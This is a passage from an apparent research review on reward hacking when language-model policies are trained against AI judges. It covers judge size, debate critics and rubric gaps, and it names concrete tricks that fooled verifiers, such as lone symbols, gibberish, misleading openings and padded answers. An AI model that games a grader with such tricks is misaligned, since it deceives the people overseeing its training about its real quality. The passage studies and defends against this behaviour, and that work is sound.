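These results are evidence against the idea that the lead alone determines the pace, but both the lead and the judge's ability may matter, with the better judge outweighing the larger lead here. We can look for a separate effect of the lead by comparing the two policies under the same judge. On the gap account, the larger policy should reach $h = 0.3$ sooner. It got there later with the 1.5-billion Qwen judge (step 17, against 14 for the smaller policy), the 3-billion Qwen judge (23 against 17) and the 3-billion Llama judge (34 against 19), and slightly earlier with the 7-billion Qwen judge (45 against 49). With that last judge, the larger policy also reached $h = 0.5$ much sooner, at about step 90 against 190, but the two plateaus were equal after the misread answers were corrected.

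One judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against it. It solved 58.5% of the test problems, nearly as many as the policy. The policy fooled it about as fast and as thoroughly as it fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, so the comparison gives no sign that using a judge smaller than the policy does special harm. But both plateaus were above 0.96, which left the smaller judge almost no room to do worse. The result also weakens the case for AUC. The 3-billion-parameter Llama judge had almost the same AUC on this policy's answers (0.70) as Qwen3-0.6B, yet the policy took nearly twice as long to fool it, and its plateau was 0.80 instead of 0.98.

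The experiment can't settle which explanation is right because the two overlap so much. For any one policy, the gap is the judge's AUC rescaled, minus a constant, so ranking the judges by gap or by AUC gives the same order. Only differences between the policies can distinguish the explanations, and two policies provide very little contrast. When Wang compared the correlations directly, the interval for the difference reached zero for both the onset and the plateau. These intervals understate the uncertainty because the calculation treats the twelve combinations as independent, although they share judges and policies.

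Both policies were also weak, and a policy's skill might start to matter only above some level that neither reached. The longest runs were 250 steps, and the small policy was still fooling the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge more and more after step 150. Every run used the same kind of problem and the same judging prompt. Collecting more data would take little compute, since the whole study took about 67 hours on A100 chips and each new combination with the small policy took at most about four and a half hours. The most useful additions would be stronger policies and a small judge from the policy's own family.

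Some evidence about judge size comes from programming, another task with checkable answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, lists an experiment in which the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, true quality stalled while the judge's score kept rising.

### Whether the same wrong answers fool other judges

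To test whether a second model would catch such errors, Wang took wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges and had the 3-billion-parameter Llama model score them without further training. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly worked on Llama, with a fooled fraction of 0.05 for the small policy's answers and −0.18 for the larger policy's. The negative value means that Llama accepted these answers less often than the policy's ordinary mistakes. Answers that had fooled the 3-billion and 7-billion Qwen judges worked somewhat better, with fooled fractions from 0.07 to 0.36, although some of those taken from the 7-billion judge were correct answers that the program had misread.

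In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found much more transfer on the same kind of problem. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems without reasoning at length, judged its own answers and trained on its own preferences. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou then had other models judge the wrong answers from before and after training. The last column of the table converts the change to the same scale as the fooled fraction.

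| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B (the policy itself) | 65% | 91% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 57% | 77% | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 76% | 92% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 48% | 57% | 0.17 |

On this scale the two studies mostly agree about Llama, which in both resisted wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. The comparison is rough because they selected their wrong answers differently. The Gemma result is a reason not to assume that another company's model will do the same. Size wasn't enough either, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was more than three times as large as the policy and, as an outside rater, would still have reported an improvement that hadn't happened.

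Zhou did find a defence that worked without a larger judge. The 4-billion model accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers even when the prompt instructed it to recompute the solution. When it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it accepted 1.2%. Seeing a finished solution had apparently drawn it towards the same result. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so

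$$\text{false-positive rate} \le 1 - s,$$

where $s$ is the share of problems it solves correctly, counting only problems that the policy got wrong. The model solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at about 7%. In a version where the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's solution, and its verdicts supplied the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

This is a more specific reason for wanting a capable judge, since a model that can't solve a problem gains nothing by trying it first. In a test on programming problems, committing to an answer first helped a judge with 8 billion parameters and slightly hurt one with 1.7 billion. The limit depends on the judge's ability and not on its lead over the policy, which seems to fit the judge account. But the policy's ability still affects the limit indirectly, because a better policy fails only on harder problems,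 where $s$ is lower. The method also needs answers that either match or don't, which rules out most tasks for which developers want a judge.

Wang's judges had to answer yes or no immediately. The same models might have been considerably harder to fool if they had worked out each answer first, so the plateaus may be better evidence about judges used this way than about models of a given size.

### A weaker judge, with and without a critic

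Kenton and colleagues let their judge reason at length, and the policy still learned to exploit it. Their models were also far more capable than Wang's. The policy trained on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The frozen judge, a smaller Gemini model, could solve about 67% of the held-out problems. The policy began slightly below that level and soon surpassed it. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share that favoured the policy.

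The researchers measured the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if its verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. In ordinary training against the judge, the reward kept rising while this coefficient fell steadily. The policy's true accuracy rose to 72.6% and then declined, compared with the 77.3% reached by training on the right answers. Training against a judge weaker than the policy could therefore produce more than half of the available improvement before hacking began to lower accuracy, while training against Wang's judges produced almost none.

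The alternative was debate training, in which the same policy also plays a critic that reads each solution and argues to the judge that it is wrong. If the solver's reward is $r$, the critic's is $1-r$. The critic's arguments are meant to make the solver's reward more accurate. After training, the developer keeps only the solver, so users never see these arguments.

With a critic, the judge's coefficient held up for much longer. Accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level, closing 45% of the gap between ordinary training and training on the right answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked or when to stop an ordinary run. Some of the stability may come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower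 learning is less likely to explain the higher peak.

The critic exploited the judge too. In early experiments without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report in their plain-language account that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

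The researchers also tested whether a second round of argument helps a weaker judge. When the judge could not reason and had to keep its replies very short, a single critique protected it much less well, and the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. When the solver could answer the critique, accuracy came close to that of the normal judge with one critique. The extra round had not helped the normal judge. A developer whose best model is already the policy could therefore use the policy's own arguments to partly compensate for a weak judge, although this is one result from one pair of models.

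Two simpler measures failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than scoring each solution separately. This test was preliminary, and a fuller one is worth running because NVIDIA's judges also compare answers in pairs. Requiring short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the later decline worse.

In another experiment, the policies trained on only a fifth of the problems. Rewards on those problems rose faster, but accuracy on new problems was lower. The policy trained on right answers lost much more reward on new problems than the one trained against the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that mathematical skill is specific to the problem, while a way of persuading the judge works on nearly all of them. If they are right, a few prompts on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a policy a trick that it then uses everywhere, and a judge that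 is better on average would be only a partial defence.

None of these experiments included a judge stronger than the policy, so they don't test the researchers' claim that hacking gets worse when the judge is the weaker model. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that a policy trained strongly enough will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training counteracts this. They note that every policy they trained against a judge without a critic learned to hack it. Wang's results with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge are at least a partial exception, since three of the small policy's four runs ended before the judge was accepting half of the remaining wrong answers, though the exception might not have held in longer runs.

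### Judges that have the right answer

A judge that is given the right answer only has to compare two results. Developers use models for this comparison because simple programs reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) found that such programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average. One rejected "45°" because the answer key had "π/4".

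They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a combined checker, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model rechecked every answer the program had rejected. With an ordinary reasoning model in this role, the policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% when the program was used alone. They then fine-tuned the same model to check answers. On a fixed test of answers that the program had not accepted, the fine-tuned model accepted 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

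The more accurate checker was worse for training. After about 450 steps, the checker's reward suddenly jumped, while the reward from GPT-4o, the gold standard, fell steeply. The policy had learned to write a single symbol such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish, which the checker accepted as matching the right answer. The best version of the policy from before the collapse scored only 55.6%. On general science questions, training with this checker left the policy at 35.9%, slightly below its score before training.

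Fine-tuning isn't always harmful. Huang and colleagues also tried a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter checker that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning. It did better still on the fixed test, and during training its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. The researchers think written reasoning gives the policy more to interfere with. Reasoning judges held up better in simulations, but comparing two short answers takes much less thought than grading an essay, so reasoning may add risk here without adding much accuracy.

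In other domains too, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is an imperfect guide to how good a policy it will train. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical, legal and financial questions with rubrics in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. The judges that agreed most with frontier models did not consistently produce the best policies, although very weak judges could do harm.

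Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of trick on checkers with up to 72 billion parameters to see whether larger checkers were harder to fool. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded for three kinds of trick. The "Math" models are versions of Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics.

| Checker | Claiming to explain the answer | Empty symbols | Misleading opening phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 12.5% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
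| Qwen2.5, 7B | 7.6% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 16.6% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 77.9% | 44.4% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 61.6% | 29.7% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72B | 37.8% | 18.9% | 4.5% |

Larger checkers were generally harder to fool, though the 32-billion model's first result was an exception. Specialization mattered more than size. Averaged over all the tricks, the 72-billion mathematics model was fooled about ten times as often as the general model of the same size (12.0% against 1.2%), even though the task was mathematics. The policy had found two of the tricks, empty symbols and gibberish, during training, and the researchers added the others. They tried every kind of trick on every checker, so the figures measure how vulnerable a checker is to these tricks, not how soon a policy would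 find one that works.

Many of the tricks fooled the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter checker, yet the policy never exploited it in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy wasn't capable enough, which would fit the gap account. But a policy with the same starting point learned the single-symbol trick when trained against the fine-tuned version, and empty symbols fooled the two versions at similar rates, 24% and 30%. The policy's ability therefore can't be the whole explanation, and chance may have determined which run found the trick.

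## Training experiments rated by people or by other models

Summaries, pictures and medical advice have no answer key, so researchers have to ask people, or models not used in training, whether training improved the outputs. These ratings are less reliable than checking against a known answer. But these are the tasks developers need a judge for, so the results are more relevant to them than results from arithmetic.

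### Early comparisons of large and small judges

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and compared the choices with people's. They also swapped the order of the summaries to see how often a model chose the same position both times, which would mean it was responding to the order rather than the content.

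| Labeler | Agreement with people | Same position chosen after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% |

The researchers then trained an Extra-Small policy using labels from either the largest or the smallest model. The labels were used to train a separate reward model, which was always Extra-Small, so the experiment tested the size of the labeler, not the training judge. People preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting policy's 71% of the time with the large labeler and 68% with the small one. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for summary length (59% in both cases).

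The large labeler's advantage shrank at each step from labels to reward model to policy. It agreed with people about 15 percentage points more often than the small labeler, but the reward model trained on its labels was only 8 points more accurate (74.2% against 66.4%), and the policy's win rate was only 3 points higher. Some of the small labeler's errors probably cancelled out before they reached the policy. Lee and colleagues labeled every pair of responses in both orders and averaged the results, which removes much of the position bias.

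The Extra-Small model was more useful in another run, where it scored each summary directly during training on a scale from 1 to 10. People preferred the resulting policy to the one trained through the reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues suspect that a reward model trained on the starting policy's answers becomes outdated as the policy changes. Developers now often prompt a large model to grade answers directly, so the grader's size can affect the whole of training, which the comparison of labelers could not show.

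In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the training judge by using PPO to train a 13-billion-parameter policy, Tülu 2, against reward models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained each size of reward model on either UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons labeled by GPT-4, or a mixture of about 260,000 comparisons from several sources. The table compares the reward models on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, and by the answers they selected or trained the policy to give.

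| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | Policy's average after PPO | Policy's GSM8K accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0% |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0% |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0% |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5% |

With UltraFeedback, the larger judge raised the best-of-16 score by 4.2 points but the trained policy's score by only 0.6, and most of that smaller gain came from school arithmetic. A newer 8-billion-parameter policy gained 0.9 points when trained with the 70-billion-parameter judge instead of an 8-billion one. The policy trained with the judge that scored highest on RewardBench had the lowest average score.

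The runs with 70-billion-parameter judges used a weaker KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05), so the comparison doesn't isolate judge size. Ivison and colleagues chose the weaker penalty because it helped with the larger judges but not the smaller ones, so the results compare each judge near its best setting. Their separate test of the penalty gives better evidence about reward hacking. As the penalty weakened, the policy's overall performance dropped sharply with the 13-billion-parameter judge and held up better with the 70-billion-parameter one.

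The main runs went through the prompts once. When the researchers continued for three passes with the larger judge, the policy kept improving on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares answers. But its score for following exact instructions peaked halfway through the first pass, and its arithmetic score peaked at the end of that pass. The reward model had learned GPT-4's preferences, so a developer who used GPT-4 as the outside rater would have trained for too long.

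In 2024 these results suggested that a much larger judge was hardly worth its cost outside mathematics. That conclusion now looks too general. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that larger direct-answer judges delayed reward hacking, a benefit that would mostly not show up in training runs as short as the earlier ones.

### Image and video generators

The largest gains from judge size come from image generation. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained two image generators, ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 and the open model FLUX.1-dev, against judges with between 1 billion and 26 billion parameters. The judges came from InternVL, a family of models that take both images and text. Each judge received the prompt, a new image and a reference image, and the reward was the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the new image was better.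 Before training, the generator made several images for each prompt, and the researchers kept those the judge ranked highest as references.

Their training method, ReFL, passes the judge's gradient to the generator. The gradient indicates which changes to an image would raise its score, whereas GRPO uses only the scores of finished answers. This probably makes learning faster, but it could also lead the generator to exploit the judge's errors sooner.

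After training, people checked whether images for 240 prompts showed what the prompts described. The table gives these scores, out of 100, beside each judge's accuracy on two fixed tests. The familiar test had 2,500 comparisons held out from the judges' training collection, and the unfamiliar one had more than 4,000 from public datasets.

| Judge | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, unfamiliar data | Seedream 3.0 | FLUX.1-dev |
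|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 74.1 | 67.0 |
| 1B | 64.7% | 69.1% | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| 2B | 69.4% | 69.6% | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| 4B | 65.4% | 71.9% | 79.5 | 72.2 |
| 8B | 74.9% | 71.9% | 81.6 | 73.0 |
| 26B | 78.4% | 80.9% | 84.8 | 73.6 |

Seedream gained less than a point from the smallest judge and 10.7 from the largest. FLUX gained 3.7 points from the smallest judge and only 2.9 more from the largest, so the value of a large judge depended heavily on the generator. The dip of 0.2 points at 4 billion parameters is too small to mean much with 240 prompts.

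Wu and colleagues conclude that a judge's accuracy on unfamiliar data predicts how well it will train a generator better than its accuracy on familiar data does. Seedream's results fit this, since the 4-billion-parameter judge trained a much better generator than the 2-billion one despite being less accurate on familiar data. But with FLUX, the five judges rank in exactly the same order by generator score as by accuracy on familiar data, with the 4-billion judge below the 2-billion one on both. Five judges are too few to establish which kind of accuracy is the better predictor.

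The pattern also held for video. People compared videos from ByteDance's Seedance 1.0 before and after training, and net preference was the share of comparisons in which the trained version was better minus the share in which it was worse. For videos made from text, net preference rose with each larger judge, from 28% with the smallest to 49% with the largest. For videos that started from an image, it rose from 29% to 47%.

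The larger generator gained more from a larger judge. Seedream 3.0 has about five times as many parameters as its Lite version. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter judge with the 26-billion one raised the full model's score by 3.2 points (from 81.6 to 84.8) and the Lite version's by 1.8 (from 65.5 to 67.3). Wu and colleagues infer that larger generators need larger judges to perform their best. The gap account implies something similar, since a more capable policy should outgrow a small judge sooner. But the larger generator may just be better at drawing what a good judge rewards, such as the right number of objects. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure whether the larger generator also exploited the small judge more.

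Changes other than judge size also helped. When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter judge on written explanations as well as verdicts, Seedream's score rose from 81.6 to 83.6. Better reference images also raised the score, from 80.6 with the two worst of 16 candidates to 83.6 with the two best. A developer could make either improvement without running a judge three times the size.

Larger judges also need enough data. *SoliReward* (2025) reports that video judges became much more accurate between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters but gained little more at 14 billion. On unfamiliar videos, the largest judge separated good examples from bad ones by a smaller margin, possibly because it overfitted its training data. The steady gains at ByteDance may have depended on a large collection of human preferences that few other developers have.

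### Reward variance as a sign of hacking

Wu and colleagues also say that their large judges resist reward hacking, and cite the variance of the reward within windows of 1,000 training iterations as proof. With the 1-billion and 2-billion-parameter judges, the reward soon settled into a narrow band. With the 26-billion-parameter judge, it varied widely until the end. They interpret a narrow band as a sign that the generator has collapsed into making uniform, high-scoring images, and a wide one as a sign that it is still exploring.

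One problem is that the reward is a probability, so its variance has a ceiling that depends on its average, $\mu$:

$$\text{variance} \le \mu(1-\mu).$$

When a judge's scores average 0.5, their variance can be as high as 0.25, but when they average 0.95, it can't exceed 0.05. A lenient judge that scores almost every image near 1 will therefore show low variance whether the images are good or bad, while a stricter judge's scores can vary more. Small judges may well be more lenient. In *RANGER* (2026), where an agent learned to search a graph of linked information, the 8-billion-parameter judge gave the highest rewards and the 128-billion-parameter judge gave the lowest.

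Each window also covers many prompts, some harder than others, so rewards could vary widely even if the generator draws nearly the same picture every time it gets a given prompt.

High variance can also accompany reward hacking. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes long training runs in which the training judge's score either levelled off or began to fluctuate strongly, while a held-out measure of quality stalled or fell. The generator had started adding people to scenes that didn't need them and drifting towards an anime style.

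Low variance can make hacking worse, but through a different mechanism. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) points out that common image judges give almost identical scores to different images of the same prompt. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so a meaningless difference of 0.005 with a spread of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 0.05 with a spread of 0.1. Training then mostly reinforces trivial features that the judge happens to favour. This can't explain the ByteDance results, though, because ReFL uses the judge's gradient. The theory of reward variance predicts faster learning from a judge whose scores are spread out, but it doesn't imply that the judge's errors will be harder to exploit.

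The human scores are much better evidence for the large judges than the variance is, because they show that the extra reward reflected something people could see. Their main limitation is that people checked only whether the image matched the prompt, and an image can match its prompt and still have unrealistic artifacts. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that generators trained against many kinds of judge produced images with such artifacts that still scored highly.

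### Weak and strong judges with the same rubric

When a judge grades with a rubric, a policy can earn undeserved reward in two ways. The judge may give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), at the data company Scale AI, call the first problem verifier failure. They designed the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to measure the two problems separately.

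One study used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, both OpenAI models. A panel of three frontier models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence training.

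Before training, the researchers compared several possible judges with the panel's majority verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both subjects, and GPT-4o-mini on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Model size was a poor predictor of agreement. GPT-OSS-20B, with a sixth as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 90% to 91% of criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active), agreed on only 62% in medicine and 68% in science, mostly because it gave credit far too easily.

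To track hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel models reject. If the judge newly marks 200 equally weighted criteria as met and all three panel models reject 80 of them, the rate is 40%.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
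|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rises from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rises from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |
| HealthBench score at start, peak and end | 21.4, 29.3, 27.7 | 21.4, 31.9, 31.6 |

HealthBench is a separate medical test, on which GPT-4.1 scored the policy using rubrics written by physicians. When the policy was trained with the weak judge, its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. When it was trained with the strong judge, the score stayed close to its peak. In both cases, the scores given by the training judge kept rising.

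The rising rate under GPT-4o-mini is strong evidence that the policy was learning to exploit it. The steady rate under GPT-OSS-120B is harder to interpret, because a judge that makes random errors would wrongly credit some new criteria at every checkpoint even if the policy was not exploiting it. Some of the panel's rejections may also be mistakes, since GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the marks of medical and science experts about as well as the individual panel members did.

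The two training judges made similar kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as listing two items when three were required. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer never stated, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea in place of the exact one. These proportions hardly changed during training, so the policy seems to have exploited ordinary grading errors more, rather than discovering a special trick. The judges already made these errors, whereas *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately plants biases in its judges.

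The researchers repeated the medical run against GPT-4o-mini with policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies scored higher with the panel, but their exploitation rates, like the smaller policy's, started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Under a simple version of the gap account, the larger policies should have exploited the judge more. The result therefore favours the judge account. It covers a wider range of policies than Gao and colleagues or Wang tested, but the policies all came from one family and each had only one run.

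These experiments compare an inaccurate judge with an accurate one, but don't isolate the effect of size. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini, and the two judges differ in many other ways. *RANGER* comes closer to isolating size because its three judges all came from Mistral, though from different product lines. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, the agent did much worse than with the 24-billion-parameter one, and worse than an existing search method. With the 128-billion-parameter judge, it did only slightly better than with the 24-billion-parameter one.

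Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that how a judge gives its verdict can matter as much as its size. They trained policies of 1.5 billion and 1.7 billion parameters with rubrics in medicine and science, using either a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the results. When the judges wrote a critique before giving a true-or-false verdict on each criterion, policies trained with the larger judge scored an average of 1.1 points out of 100 higher than those trained with the smaller one. Having the small judge give its verdict before the critique raised scores by 1.8 points. When both judges gave the verdict first, the larger one had no advantage, even though the final grader was from the same model family. The researchers suggest that a weak judge's critique often contains a mistake that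 then distorts its verdict.

In the same study, a less accurate judge again trained better policies. When GPT-OSS-20B rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, its accuracy fell in all four settings, but the policies did better in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produce fewer ties, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all have the same score.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

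Calling three frontier models for every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't:

1. The program gives the policy a question together with its rubric $C$, and the policy writes ten answers.
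2. For each answer $y$, the program calculates the average log-probability per token that the policy gives it with the rubric in view.
3. It repeats the calculation with only the question $x$ in view, as in training.
4. It subtracts the first figure from the second and averages over 300 questions.

For an answer with $|y|$ tokens, the result is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, C)\Big].$$

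Suppose the average log-probability is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it. The gap is then −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as likely without the rubric as with it. As the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric, the gap moves towards zero. If the gap stops closing while the judge's score keeps rising, the policy is probably earning the extra score in some other way.

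The method works only if the answers written with the rubric are good. In medicine, the panel gave the starting model 0.75 out of 1 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. The score with the rubric visible stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training with the weak judge. The policy could already write answers that met most of the criteria, and mainly had to learn which criteria to expect.

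In all four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). The gap peaked, meaning it came closest to zero, within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak judge in medicine, both peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and at step 200 for the 14-billion one. For the 32-billion policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400. The training judge's own score peaked at or near the end of every main run, so someone watching only that score would have had no reason to stop a run that was getting worse.

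The practical benefit was modest in these runs. Across the three policy sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest would have given a checkpoint at most 0.13 points below the peak on the panel's 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points below for the checkpoint with the highest training reward. For comparison, the 7-billion-parameter policy gained about 13 points between the start and its peak. The signal would be more useful in a run where quality collapsed after the peak, but nobody has shown that it still works in such runs.

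The measure can also miss problems that the rubric ignores, because it tracks how closely the policy's answers resemble ones written to satisfy the rubric. If the rubric is incomplete, the gap can keep closing while the answers get worse. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap was still closing at the end, but by then frontier models that couldn't see the rubric preferred the starting model.

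### Gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the starting model's answers with those of the policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

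| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers classified nearly 13,000 rubric criteria. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 52% to 50%. Answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. This fits the explanation that the policy learned to add anything that might be in a rubric, but the researchers didn't test this directly by training a policy with rebalanced rubrics.

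The instructions to the judges may have exaggerated the reversal. When judging without the rubric, the panel had to rate conciseness separately and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes what the rubrics encouraged. Human raters might have valued the extra completeness more, but none took part in this comparison. The decline was also much smaller on HealthBench's questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points.

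A stronger training judge reduced the loss of quality but didn't eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by about 1 point with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. With the weak judge, both the judge's errors and the rubric's omissions lowered quality. With the strong judge, most of the remaining loss probably came from the omissions, and a still larger judge applying the same rubric would have kept rewarding them.

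The frontier models detected the decline when they judged without the rubric. A developer who trains with rubrics could therefore ask a large model that isn't part of the training for an overall judgment. If that model used the training rubric, it would approve the same padded answers.

How the reward combines the criteria also matters. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), policies trained on medical consultations met more of the rubric, but their answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged on separate criteria from physicians. The paper attributes this to the usual weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for missing the most important point by collecting credit for minor ones. In one example, the trained policy wrote 2,165 characters before advising a call to 911. Grouping the same criteria so that related ones had to be met together recovered a third of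 the loss in appropriateness. Shortening the answers recovered almost none, so length was probably a symptom of the problem and not its cause.

*Rubric Dropout* also changes the reward, by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. The judge still grades all the answers to a question on the same criteria, so the comparison stays fair, but a policy can't rely on a fixed template to collect the same points every time. Like the grouped criteria, this takes no more compute than ordinary rubric training and doesn't require a larger judge.

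## Measurements of errors that judge and policy share

Even a judge with a good rubric may accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. To estimate how often this happens, researchers give many finished models the same questions and compare their mistakes, without training any of them against a judge. This takes far less compute than a training run, so some studies cover hundreds of models. These studies measure errors that a policy could exploit, but don't show which ones it would learn to exploit in training.

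### Counting shared errors

Suppose a policy and a judge each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge accepts any answer that it would have given itself. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the questions, so the judge misses 4/20 = 20% of the policy's errors. If both are wrong on 12% of the questions, the judge misses 12/20 = 60% of the policy's errors.

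Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from their accuracies alone. In the example, both are right on 72% of questions and both wrong on 12%, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.84. Independent models would match on 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so $k$ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Subtracting $c_{\text{exp}}$ matters because two good models match on most questions just by being right.

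The table adds a more accurate judge to the example. The policy is 80% accurate throughout.

| Judge | Both wrong | Policy's wrong answers accepted | Policy's right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, independent errors | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% accurate, many shared errors | 12% | 60% | 10% |
| 90% accurate, mostly shared errors | 8% | 40% | 2.5% |

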